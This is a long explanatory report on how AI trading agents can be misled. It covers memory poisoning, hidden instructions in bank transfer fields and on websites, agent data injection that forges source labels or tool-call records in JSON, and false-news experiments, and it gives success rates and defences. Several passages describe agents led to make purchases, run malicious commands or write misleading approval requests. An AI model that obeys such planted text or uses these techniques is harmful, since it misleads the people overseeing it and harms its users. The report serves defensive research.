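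Deleting the note from the mailbox does not remove it from the system. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store* points out that embeddings, prompt logs and caches also hold derived data. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot revealed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. The fund therefore has to remove the embeddings and cached copies too. It should usually keep one copy of the note in an archive that agents can't search, so that investigators can see what misled the agents.

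### What the FINOS framework asks for

The FINOS AI Governance Framework is a catalogue of risks and controls that FINOS members wrote for financial firms. FINOS (2025) added the poisoning of agents' memory to the catalogue in version 2, and FINOS (2026) published version 3 in October. A companion catalogue, the *Multi-Agent Reference Architecture*, turns the framework's controls into specific requirements. This companion is still a development build, with 23 controls and 32 threats.

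FINOS says firms must check data for sensitive or malicious content before converting it to embeddings, and must reject, redact or flag what they find. Its *Data Filtering From External Knowledge Bases* adds rules on which sources the software may index. The FINOS framework's guidance on filtering internal sources mainly covers confidentiality measures, such as masking customers' names and removing trade secrets. Under the same guidance, firms should also record what filtering they have done and why.

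None of these filters would necessarily stop the Alder summary. It contains no secrets or malicious code, and it comes from the fund's own research folder, which is presumably an approved source. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation* requires firms to prevent one agent from reading or changing another's memory without authorisation, but the June agent is allowed to read the research folder. FINOS also requires firms to give people and programs only the access they need, which would help if the fund applied that rule to stop the research agent from writing to the folder.

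FINOS also requires answers based on retrieved content to cite their sources, and it requires firms to keep the link between each answer and those sources. The June agent could comply fully by citing the summary. A manager who followed the citation would find a document by "Research" and could reasonably stop there, unless the summary's record listed the unsigned note as a source.

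## Retrieved text that acts as an order or forges its source

The unsigned note about Alder Foods misled the fund's agents because they believed its claim. Retrieved text can also lead a model to follow unauthorized orders or to mistake who wrote something.

### Why a model can obey its data

Software on an ordinary computer can mark an area of memory as data only, and the processor then won't run anything stored there. A language model has no such mechanism for separating instructions from data, since everything in its context is one sequence of text and any part of it can affect what the model writes next. Special markers show where a tool's reply begins and ends, and developers train models not to follow instructions inside that reply, but nothing enforces this.

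Instruction injection occurs when a model follows text in retrieved data as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. Suppose the recall story ends with an instruction for any AI system that reads it to sell its whole Alder holding. If the planner then writes a sell order for 40,000 shares, the injection has worked, even if the recall is real.

The fund can't solve this by deleting every sentence that gives an order. An analyst's note may properly say "sell above $55", and the planner should treat that as the analyst's opinion and weigh it as evidence. The same sentence becomes an injection if the planner simply follows it as an instruction.

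### A phishing message by bank transfer

Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, tested the assistant in a large European bank's app. It sent a customer's account a transfer of a cent or two, with instructions in the description field. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the transfer and followed the instructions. It showed the customer a phishing message that posed as a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message can mention the customer's real transactions, which makes it more convincing than an ordinary phishing e-mail.

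The bank's existing injection filters missed this text because it resembled ordinary transaction data and contained none of the usual phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Blue41 and the bank discussed remedies that included showing the assistant fewer of these fields and restricting the links it could produce. Blue41 reports that the bank's fixes worked. The weakness is plausible, but the evidence is a single demonstration by a vendor, with no success rate given.

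A fund has many fields like this, such as the memo on a trade confirmation or the free text in a custodian's message about a dividend. They arrive inside structured records, so the fund's checks for hidden text in documents may not cover them.

### Websites that ask agents for money

The injection against the bank's assistant was part of a test, but criminals have also put injections on the open web. Zscaler, also a security vendor, describes two such campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

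The first site poses as the documentation for a piece of programming software and uses keywords to climb the search results. Text placed off-screen, where people won't see it, tells AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The site repeats the instruction in metadata meant for search engines, which some agents may trust more than the page itself. It then takes payment by card or in cryptocurrency and displays a fake key.

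Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox with each of 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is no good evidence that an agent in real use has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the price on the site, and the site is also set up to charge human visitors.

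Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low prices may be meant to stay within agents' usual spending limits. The fund's limit of 10,000 Alder shares a day has the same weakness, because an attacker who guesses it can ask for 9,000. Some related sites offered market analyses for a small fee, so a research agent could plausibly find one.

The second site imitates DeBank, which tracks cryptocurrency portfolios. It contains hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official site, and its metadata gives the real DeBank's address as the publisher's. No model accepted the fake when the official site was also provided. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was provided with other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. A fund could keep a list of official addresses and have ordinary software, rather than a model, check each page's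 address against the list.

### How often injection works on recent models

AI developers now test their models against injection before release. The table gives some results from 2026. The Claude results come from Anthropic's own system cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 and by Digital Applied (2026) for the two later models. The GPT-5.6 results come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

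| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an attacker who adapts, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same coding test | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules | 0.05% |
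| GPT-5.6 Sol | Orders hidden in material that a tool supplies | 3.77% |

The rates depend heavily on the task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but not every attempt when it was controlling a screen. According to NeuralTrust, another security vendor, OpenAI's June tests gave GPT-5.6 Sol a perfect 1.000 with connectors but 0.910 with function calls. An agent that fetches Alder's price through a tool is closer to the function-call case.

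Attack success rates also depend on the attacker. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. Against the older GPT-5.1, it found a successful indirect injection in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. A low rate against human attackers may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would do against a determined attacker with a good model of their own.

Attackers can also try more than once, which raises their chance of success, though by less than if the attempts were independent. If each attempt independently succeeded 3.77% of the time, 20 planted stories would have a 54% chance of at least one success. At 17.8% per attempt, independence would give Opus 4.6 a failure rate of 98% by the 20th attempt, but the rate had reached only 78.6% by the 200th. Evidently, attacks almost never work in some scenarios and work quickly in others. A fund should therefore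 find out which of its own tasks are weak, because it can't learn that from an average over a developer's tests.

Instruction injection is still a danger, but it is shrinking, at least for funds that use recent models. Hidden instructions also had only a weak effect on the trading agent in Wang and Saxena's experiments. Attackers now have more reason to try text that contains no instructions.

### Agent data injection

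*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data injection, an attack in which the model misreads text in an untrusted field as trusted data, such as the name of a source.

They divide the agent's data into a trusted and an untrusted part, D = (D_T, D_U). D_T is whatever the tool or the agent itself generates, such as field names, the sender of an e-mail or the record of which tools have run. D_U is whatever an outsider can write, such as the body of the e-mail. They write the model's output as LLM(I, D) because it depends on both its instructions I and this data.

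An attacker can only add text to the untrusted part. If D_A is the attacker's text and ‖ means "with this embedded in it", the model always receives (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A). Instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

so the model behaves almost as if the attacker had written part of its instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

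and the model behaves almost as if the tool itself had supplied the attacker's text. It still does what the user asked, but with false data. A monitor that looks for an agent departing from its task may therefore see nothing wrong.

### Why almost-right punctuation works

Agents often receive data as JSON, a format that uses quotation marks, colons and curly brackets to show where each field and record begins and ends. A comment may contain a quotation mark, so the software escapes it by putting a backslash in front of it. A parser, the program that reads the format, follows fixed rules and treats the escaped mark as part of the comment.

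A language model has no parser, so it infers from patterns where a field ends. An escaped quotation mark followed by something like a field name looks a lot like the start of a new field. Models have presumably also learned from a lot of badly formatted text, where it is usually right to read a formatting error as what the writer intended. An attack on a model can therefore work with characters that are only nearly right, while older attacks on databases and websites need exactly the right ones because they target a parser.

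Suppose the vendor's feed includes readers' comments below each story. Under a story about Alder's new packaging, someone posts a comment formatted to look like the end of that record and the start of another. The fake record names the vendor as its source and reports a recall.

| | What the parser finds | What the model may find |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | One | Two |
| Source of the recall claim | A reader | The vendor |
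| Integrity level of the claim | 0 | 1 |

The rumour now has the vendor's integrity level without having passed any check. Nothing in the fund's store or the vendor's systems has changed, and the vendor's digital signature is still valid because the vendor did send that comment.

The attacker has to know how the records are laid out, which any customer of the vendor can probably see. Choi and colleagues recovered other formats by reading open-source code, inspecting programs on their own machines or prompting the model to output them. Choi told The Hacker News that a company's large and small models tend to share a format, so an attacker can get it from the smaller one, which is easier to break.

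### Results on models and products

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases, asking simple questions about a tool's reply, such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data. Depending on the model, it worked 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON and 33.3% to 100% on web pages. On web pages, the attacker could use real punctuation characters because the web agents in the study don't escape them.

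The choice of characters made little difference on JSON. With GPT-5.2, escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time, curly ones 43.3% and dollar signs 38.8%. Fake fields that didn't form a complete record succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time across the six models, so the models seem to respond more to a record's overall structure than to any one character.

The attack also worked on agent products already in use. Three web agents bought a product when they were trying to click "Read More", because a planted product review reused the number they had given the "Buy Now" button. Three coding agents ran a command from a stranger whose comment appeared to come from someone in charge of the project.

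A third attack forged the record of a tool call. The coding agent treated the record as evidence that it had already inspected a piece of software and found it harmless, so it approved the real, malicious version. In the Alder case, a planted comment could contain a fake record of the planner asking a second vendor, which confirmed the recall. The planner would then skip the check most likely to expose the rumour.

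Requiring human approval gave little protection. The coding agents asked for approval before running a command, but one approval message described the malicious command as the project maintainer's suggestion. A request to approve "Sell 10,000 Alder shares following the vendor's recall report" could mislead a manager in much the same way.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack is valid, according to The Hacker News. Choi said that none of them had told the team of a fix, and there was no public report of a real attack. The models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the training that made models resist hidden orders doesn't cover this problem, so getting better at resisting those orders may not help here.

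### Results against defences

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 96 everyday office, banking and travel tasks, using 108 data injections and 935 instruction injections. With no added defence, the data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time and the instruction injections 0.2% of the time. The instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence.

A filter that scans incoming text for injections flagged none of the 108 data injections, and 54 of them (50.0%) succeeded, compared with 53 without the filter. A second model that checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request reduced the success rate to 45.4%. It referred 14 of the attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one. With four designs that restrict the agent or separate its parts, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 40.7%. Only the strictest tracking of where each piece of data came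 from stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

Only nine of the 108 data injections concerned banking, and none concerned trading, so these percentages are a poor forecast of the risk to the fund. The gap between the two kinds of attack is still large enough to take seriously.

Two simpler remedies act on the data itself. One strips out any character that could be mistaken for structure. On JSON, this cut the attack's success rate to 3.0% or less, but the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from over 81% to about 70%. It would work worse on financial text, because the stripped characters include dollar signs and the round brackets that mark losses.

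The other remedy adds a random code to each field name and tells the model to trust only fields with the right code, so an attacker would have to guess the code to forge a field. This also cut the JSON attack's success rate to 3.0% or less, with little loss of accuracy, but 28.7% of attacks in the agent tests still succeeded. Most of these added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a total, and the agent counted it despite its wrong code. A forged report could be counted in the same way if the manager asks how many outlets have reported the Alder recall, so ordinary software should do the counting.

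### Keeping the source label outside the text

The source name that the planner reads is itself just more text, so nothing that matters should depend on it alone. The fund's software already knows where each record came from. It can keep that information in a table that the planner cannot change, and consult the table whenever the planner proposes an order:

1. At ingestion, the software gives each author's text its own record and a random identifier. A reader's comment becomes a separate record from the story above it, even though the vendor delivered both.
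2. To propose a sale, the planner has to give the identifier of each record it relies on and quote the relevant sentence exactly.
3. The order software looks up each identifier, confirms that the sentence is in that record, and takes the source from the table.
4. It then applies the fund's rule, for example that a sale based on news needs at least one report that a licensed vendor wrote or published as its own.

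The forged recall fails this test whichever identifier the planner cites. If the identifier is made up, the lookup finds nothing. If the attacker copied it from a genuine vendor story, the quoted sentence isn't in that story, which is why the second step requires a quotation. If it is the comment's own identifier, the table shows that a reader wrote the text.

The approval screen should also take the source from the table, so that the manager sees "Source: reader comment" even if the planner names a different source. For data fetched live, the software that receives the vendor's reply has to supply the source.

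The fund should show the planner the source label, preferably with a random code. Without it, the planner can't sensibly weigh a recall story that could come from a vendor or an anonymous reader, and its research will get worse. The planner sees only a copy of the label, so a forged copy can mislead its reasoning but can't change the table that the order software uses.

Forged text can still do damage by influencing the planner's reasoning. Suppose the planner treats the forged recall report as true, and Alder slips from $50 to $49 that afternoon. The planner proposes selling 10,000 shares and cites only the price, which is genuine and correctly labelled, so the order passes. A forged report of good news could instead lead the planner to keep shares it should sell, and then there is no order to check.

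The software could close the first gap by applying its rule to every record the planner has read, not just those it cites. But this is Biba's low-water-mark policy again, and an agent that had opened a single comment could no longer trade. A less restrictive fix is to follow Blue41's advice and withhold fields the model doesn't need. The planner can usually answer the manager's question about Alder without readers' comments, so the software can leave them out.

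## Experiments with false news on trading agents

Leaving readers' comments out of an agent's input does not protect it from a false story in a field it needs. In information injection, an attacker publishes false content that contains no hidden instructions, and the agent accepts it as evidence and acts on it. For example, someone might invent a recall of Alder's soup on social media, causing the fund's agent to sell shares.

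Knowledge poisoning requires write access to the fund's store, while information injection needs only a public post that the news feed picks up. Information injection also differs from instruction injection because the agent sticks to its intended task of reading the news and trading on it. Every source label can be correct, so there may be no forgery to detect. The technique predates AI agents. In 2013, a hoax tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account briefly drove down US stock prices.

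### One small agent and 15 stocks

Wang and Saxena tested false news on their single-call agent, using 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In the main experiment, 25 short false texts, each tried ten times on every stock, changed 62% of decisions. Texts that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14%, or 16% excluding those that told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Randomness in the model doesn't explain these results, because decisions never changed in 150 repeat runs on genuine news alone.

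False reports of concrete events changed 79% of decisions, compared with 65% for made-up panels of technical indicators and 51% for vague claims about investors' mood. Two of the texts changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other said that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. The ten runs on each stock are not independent, so Wang and Saxena count each text's result as 15 successes out of 15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100%.

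In a further 990 runs covering 22 kinds of event, the false texts changed 543 decisions, and 474 of those (87%) went in the direction the text suggested. With vague stories, only 52% of the changed decisions did.

The agent's decisions depended on which company a story was about. Text that named a different company changed only 7% of them. Adding as many as 240 other headlines to the feed gave no protection in a test on three stocks. Those headlines were general market commentary, so they did not contradict the false claim.

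### Wording and the agent's own plans

When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the cue of urgency from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim itself was the same. This result comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording. It may not hold for other systems, since a study that fed fabricated articles to AI forecasters found that the claimed publisher made no difference. Genuine breaking news also has named sources and urgent wording, so a filter that removed these features would make the agent ignore real recalls.

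The attacks' success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. The false indicator panels changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but 12% when it was about to buy, because the real indicators in its context already supported buying and the false panel pointed the same way. False events reversed every planned purchase and changed 69% of planned holds. In a test on five stocks, a cautious setting that let the agent trade only when highly confident reduced the attacks' average success rate from 70% to 28%. All of the benefit over the middle setting came from the three stocks the agent had planned to hold.

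The fund already owns Alder shares, and the main results are of little use for that case. When the GPT-4o-mini agent owned a stock, its normal decision was to sell the whole position, so false bad news changed nothing and the success rate was zero. That is a quirk of the test and doesn't mean owners are safe. An earlier paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), gave a position to three much newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold everything after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000.

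### Stronger models

In the main experiments, a label marked the false text as adversarial. No real attacker would add such a label, so the 62% is probably too low for this agent. Wang and Saxena then removed the label, placed the text among ordinary headlines and tested four models from three companies. The text changed 46% of decisions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60% by GPT-4o-mini, 70% by GPT-4.1-mini and 72% by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With the label, it had changed 0% of the Claude model's decisions, so labeling the attacks in a test can make a model look immune. These rates come from only three stocks and from the 12 event texts that had worked best on the original agent, and an average text would change fewer decisions.

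GPT-5, a larger reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of configurations, even with the label in place. On the same five texts and five stocks, the rate was 44% for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 ignored the false report of an arrest for the two stocks in which it had no position, but often acted on it for the three it held.

Wang and Saxena argue that a stronger model can detect when a text contradicts the figures in its context, but has nothing to check an invented event, such as an arrest, against. GPT-4o's results fit this account, since false indicator panels never changed its decision while false events did so 93% of the time. GPT-5's results fit less well, because the panels changed 60% of its decisions. Their claim about invented events is more convincing, and agrees with Park and colleagues' findings on claims an agent can't check.

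### How much trading a false story can force

To estimate the money involved, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Each piece of false good news led it to trade about $16,000 of stock, or about 80% of what it could spend. The percentage is more useful because the dollar amount depends on the size of the account. If 125 such agents read the same post and reacted the same way, they would trade $2 million in total, as much as the fund's whole Alder holding.

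The trades that false news triggered did not always lose money. Accounts that received false good news every day ended up $1,309 better off on average than accounts that received none, largely because one of the six stocks, Micron, rose strongly. False bad news cost accounts $309 on average. The false good news also made accounts riskier, increasing their largest fall from a peak by 7.9 percentage points. The attacker chose the trades, but whether they made money depended on the market. The attacker would also need capital and a brokerage account to profit, and is assumed to have neither.

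The damage could be greater if many agents sold at once, because their orders would push the price down. Wang and Saxena simulated a market containing hundreds of agents that decide as the three newer models did. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Real agents run on different models, follow different instructions and check the news at different times, so the simulation is better evidence of how such a crash could happen than of how likely it is.

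### False news in a team of agents

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, studied a larger system in which language models play all the roles in a trading firm. Several analysts read prices, news, social media and company accounts, two researchers argue for and against the investment, a trader proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one. The system made daily decisions on four large American stocks and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026, for a total of 305 asset-days.

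Na and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced the action the attacker wanted on a day when the team would otherwise have done something else. Replacing 10% of the news articles with false ones succeeded 21.8% of the time when the aim was to sell and 19.1% when it was to buy. Adding hidden instructions to 10% of the social media posts succeeded 29.8% and 24.0% of the time, respectively. These differences are too small to be statistically clear, but the instructions evidently did at least as well as false news, unlike in Wang and Saxena's experiments.

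One possible reason is that the hidden text told an analyst how to interpret a post, which is a smaller request than telling a trader to abandon its strategy. The false articles were also at a disadvantage because each kept the numerical sentiment score of the article it replaced, so a story about excellent earnings could have a lukewarm score.

The most effective attack by far was on the risk manager. The attacker inserted text ahead of its usual input, claiming the authority to suspend the risk controls. The final decision then matched the attacker's goal 95.5% of the time when the goal was to sell and 98.9% when it was to buy. This attack requires access to the prompts inside the firm's system, so a public post could not carry it out. Rewriting the trader's instructions succeeded less than 20% of the time, perhaps because an uncompromised risk manager still reviewed the result. Na and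 colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of the risk manager's position from that of the forceful text used against it. Even so, it seems unwise to give one language model both the safety check and the final decision.

### Why changed decisions and losses diverge

Na and colleagues also calculated the financial effect of each changed decision by replacing one day's decision in a simulated $100,000 account with the one made under attack, then comparing the final balances. The attack on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions but cost the account only $43 per attempt on average, and the typical successful attempt cost nothing. False news changed about 20% of decisions, and the account gained $4 per attempt.

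The zeros occurred because the account was always either fully invested or entirely in cash, so an attack that changed "hold" to "buy" had no effect if the account already owned the stock. When an attack did change the holding, the price might move in either direction afterward.

Attacks that lasted all three months did more visible harm. Without an attack, one version of the system, in which analysts vote, beat holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points. False news that pushed it towards buying cut that lead to 0.3 points.

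But even a lasting attack can leave returns almost unchanged. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attacked an agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in 2023. False items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved and changed 27% of its decisions, yet its return fell only from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three rival attacks changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%. A fund that judged its agent's safety by profits could therefore miss an attack. When the agent also had a summary of recent price patterns to compare with the news, the share of changed decisions fell to 18%.

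### False feeds and hijacked data tools

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured returns rather than success rates. It replayed October 2025 trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks, with $5,000 in starting capital. An agent that chose its own tools returned 11.6% with genuine news, 7.8% with no news and 5.3% with false news.

A second agent, which followed fixed stages of analysis and decision, returned 5.8% with false news. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed stages partly protected it. The evidence is thin, because they don't report what the agent earned with genuine news, and its undisturbed runs in their other tests returned only about 1%. It also kept 27% of its money invested on average, compared with 69% for the first agent, so it had less money at risk from any mistake.

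In another test, a counterfeit MCP server took over the first agent's price and news tools. On 22 October it reported that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and that Apple had fallen 60% to $100. The agent spent $1,900 on the two stocks. The next day the server reported that both had recovered, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and made no trades. This was a single sequence of events, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. A range check like the one described earlier, with a 20% limit, would have held back the first false prices.

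The fixed-stage agent did far worse when the false data concerned its own holdings. Its software kept listing shares it did not own, so the agent kept selling, built up a large short position in a rising market and lost 61% of its money. A fund should therefore reconcile the agent's record of its Alder holding with the custodian's before each order, even if every price and news story is accurate.

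### Why the headline rates differ

The success rates for false news run from about 19% to 62%, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Study | What counted as success | False content | System | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Any change in action or number of shares | One item added to the feed | One call to GPT-4o-mini | 62% |
| Na and colleagues | A change to the attacker's chosen action | 10% of articles | Team of agents, mainly GPT-4.1 | 19–22% |
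| Liu and colleagues | Any change in action | 69% of retrieved items | One agent with a memory | 27% |

The definition of success explains only a small part of the gap. In the 990 runs for which Wang and Saxena report direction, counting any change as a success gives a rate of 55%. Counting only changes in the intended direction lowers it to 48%, which is still more than twice the rate for Na and colleagues.

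The share of false content doesn't explain much either. When Na and colleagues raised it from 10% to 80%, the success rate of false news that encouraged buying rose only from 19% to 31%. One false item among 240 others misled Wang and Saxena's agent.

The structure of the system probably matters more. When Na and colleagues gave all the information to a single GPT-4.1 agent, attacks that encouraged buying succeeded 70% of the time, close to the rates for Wang and Saxena's single agent. With several agents, the rate fell to 29–48%. These figures combine false news with two other attacks, so the comparison is rough.

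Structure can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also attacked a single agent and changed only 27% of its decisions. Their false stories were small edits to genuine news, such as a different figure or cause, while Wang and Saxena's most successful texts announced dramatic events. Liu and colleagues also changed the agent's prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence, so the 27% doesn't measure the effect of false news alone.

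None of these rates is a good estimate for the fund. Its agent may use a newer model, and Alder gets less coverage than Apple or Bitcoin, so the agent would have less genuine news to weigh against a false story. The fund would learn more by planting false stories in a test copy of its own system and recording how many shares the agent tries to sell.

### Hierarchy, debate and voting

Wang and Saxena tested whether using several agents makes a trading system harder to mislead. They compared a single agent with three multi-agent arrangements on eight stocks, using the same final trader in each. The attack succeeded against the single agent 75% of the time. A chain, in which a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator and then to the trader, reduced this to 28%. A "star", in which three analysts report to an aggregator that writes a summary for the trader, reduced it to 9%. In the third arrangement,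 three analysts debated the stock over two rounds before the trader decided, and the attack still succeeded 74% of the time.

In all three arrangements, the false story reached an intermediate agent's output in every run. In the star arrangement, the aggregator compared the story with the other analysts' findings and passed on a cautious summary, and the trader usually declined to act. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a consensus.

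Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, also found that the way agents are organized can limit the damage. Using one month of historical data, they fed false, relentlessly negative posts about Apple to several systems running on GPT-4o-mini. These made up between 15% and 75% of the posts the systems read. A single agent's return fell by 5 to 6 percentage points. When three analysts reported to one coordinator, the return fell by 0.6 to 4.4 points. It fell by at most 1.3 points in two more elaborate designs. In one, separate coordinators looked for good and bad signs and a third combined their reports. In the other, three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources.

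With a second small model, the plain team did no better than the single agent once about half the posts were false, but the two elaborate designs still lost less than one point. Adding agents therefore seems to help mainly when one of them has to compare the false story with different evidence. The result covers one stock in one month, and the attacker did not try to adapt to the defences.

Voting is harder to judge. Na and colleagues gave three analysts the same jobs in four arrangements and measured how often feeding false news to one of them led to the action the attacker wanted. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

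| Arrangement | GPT-4.1, to sell | GPT-4.1, to buy | Qwen3, to sell | Qwen3, to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7 | 44.2 | 4.1 | 43.4 |
| Analysts revise after reading each other, then average | 1.7 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 85.4 |
| Chain | 5.2 | 41.6 | 23.2 | 77.6 |
| One decision-maker reads all reports | 5.6 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

With GPT-4.1, voting blocked almost every attempt to force a sale but was the worst arrangement against attempts to force a purchase. On about 45% of the days when an attack was possible, at least one of the other two analysts already wanted to buy, so the misled analyst supplied the second vote. When an attacker could influence two of the three analysts, false news produced a purchase 69% of the time. If the Alder agent used voting, and its price analyst voted to sell while its accounts analyst voted to hold, false news of a recall that persuaded the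 news analyst to sell would create a majority for selling.

Qwen3's figures for buying are less reliable because it already chose to buy on most days, which left only 45 to 106 days to attack. Its figures for selling still show that an arrangement can work well with one model and be the worst with another. When analysts could revise their reports after reading each other's, GPT-4.1 made almost no false sales, but Qwen3 made more than under any other arrangement. As in the debate, an analyst that reads a colleague's false report may accept it instead of correcting it.

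The results for a single decision-maker seem to conflict with the success of the star. This may be because the star uses separate agents to weigh the reports and to trade, though neither study tests this. The fund could sensibly start with an aggregator that must compare the recall story with Alder's price and accounts before a separate trader sees it. Checking the story with a second source would still be stronger, because the star's analysts all read the same feed and can disagree about what a recall would mean for Alder without finding out whether it happened.

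## Telling a false report from a true one

A filter that reads each story and blocks the false ones would be the simplest way to keep a false report of a recall of Alder's soup from reaching the planner. It can only work if a story's text contains some evidence of whether the story is true.

### The argument against text-only filters

Suppose the vendor carries the sentence "Alder Foods recalled its best-selling soup this morning." If Alder did so, the sentence is true. If somebody made it up, exactly the same sentence is false. Wang and Saxena build a general argument on cases like this:

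1. A fabricated report can have the same form as a true one.
2. The filter has nothing to go on but the text.
3. So a rule that blocks the fabricated report also blocks the true one.

Probability theory gives a more exact version. Let F be the share of fabricated reports that a filter flags, and G the share of genuine reports that it flags. For any filter that reads only the text,

F − G ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance between the text of fabricated reports and the text of genuine ones. It is 0 if every wording is equally common in both, and 1 if the two never share a wording. If d is 0, a filter that catches 90% of fabricated reports must also block 90% of genuine ones.

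The first premise is only that a fabricated report can match a true one, and many don't. Some contain a detail that is plainly wrong, and text from a language model often has statistical traces. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. Their fabricated articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, against 8.9 for genuine news. A filter set to remove 5% of genuine articles removed every fabricated one. When they raised the randomness setting of the model that wrote the articles, the filter caught only 31% of them, and those it missed still changed 67% of opposing forecasts to the attacker's side.

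The second premise is also too strong if the filter is a language model, because it has background knowledge. Its training data may include the fact that Alder doesn't make soup, or that the chief executive named in the story left last year. But news is mostly about events after a model's training, and background knowledge can also make a lie more plausible. In 2021, a false press release announced that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Case and Hajric (2021) point out that Walmart had advertised earlier that year for someone to develop a blockchain strategy. That information would have given a filter more reason to let the story through.

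Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, showed four recent models 975 news passages, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. On average, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages and 46% of the genuine ones. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 92% of the fabricated passages and 20% of the genuine ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 100% and 68%. When told that exactly one passage in a set of five was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. So the models are fairly good at ranking passages by how suspicious they look, but bad at choosing the threshold for calling a passage fabricated.

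This partial separation is of limited use because false stories are rare. If one alarming story in 500 is false, 1,000 stories contain two false ones. The average filter would flag both, along with about 456 true ones, so a flag would raise the chance that a story is false only from 0.2% to 0.4%. A story that passed would have about a one in 13,000 chance of being false, but that figure holds only while attackers write the kind of article that the filter catches.

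Zhang and Stadie also changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles. A filter built on three of the models could hardly tell these from ordinary genuine passages, removing 35% of the altered articles and 34% of the genuine passages. The argument is therefore about right for careful attackers, though too pessimistic about careless ones. Wang and Saxena apply it only to filters that judge a single item before anyone has verified it, so it doesn't rule out comparing the item with other evidence.

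### What one fabricated article can do

In their main experiments, Zhang and Stadie studied an attacker who knows only the question a forecasting system will answer, has no access to the system, and publishes one false article. The experiments used 183 questions about stocks, such as a company's return over the next five days, and 308 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets about sports, politics and economic data. For each question, a language model outside the test wrote a news report of an invented event. The reports contained no forecasts and no instructions to the forecasting model.

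The first experiment placed the false article at the top of five retrieved passages. Zhang and Stadie counted a forecast as reversed if it contradicted the article at first and matched it afterwards. The article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts on the stock questions, averaged over three models, and 74% on the prediction-market questions, averaged over four. Across all five models in the study, the rate for stocks ranged from 75% to 97%. Forecasts on political questions reversed most often, at 88%, and those on sports least often, at 51%.

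Random variation explains little of this, since running the system again without the article reversed only 17% of the stock forecasts. The false claim also mattered more than simply adding a new document, because the fabricated article changed 64% of stock decisions, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same position.

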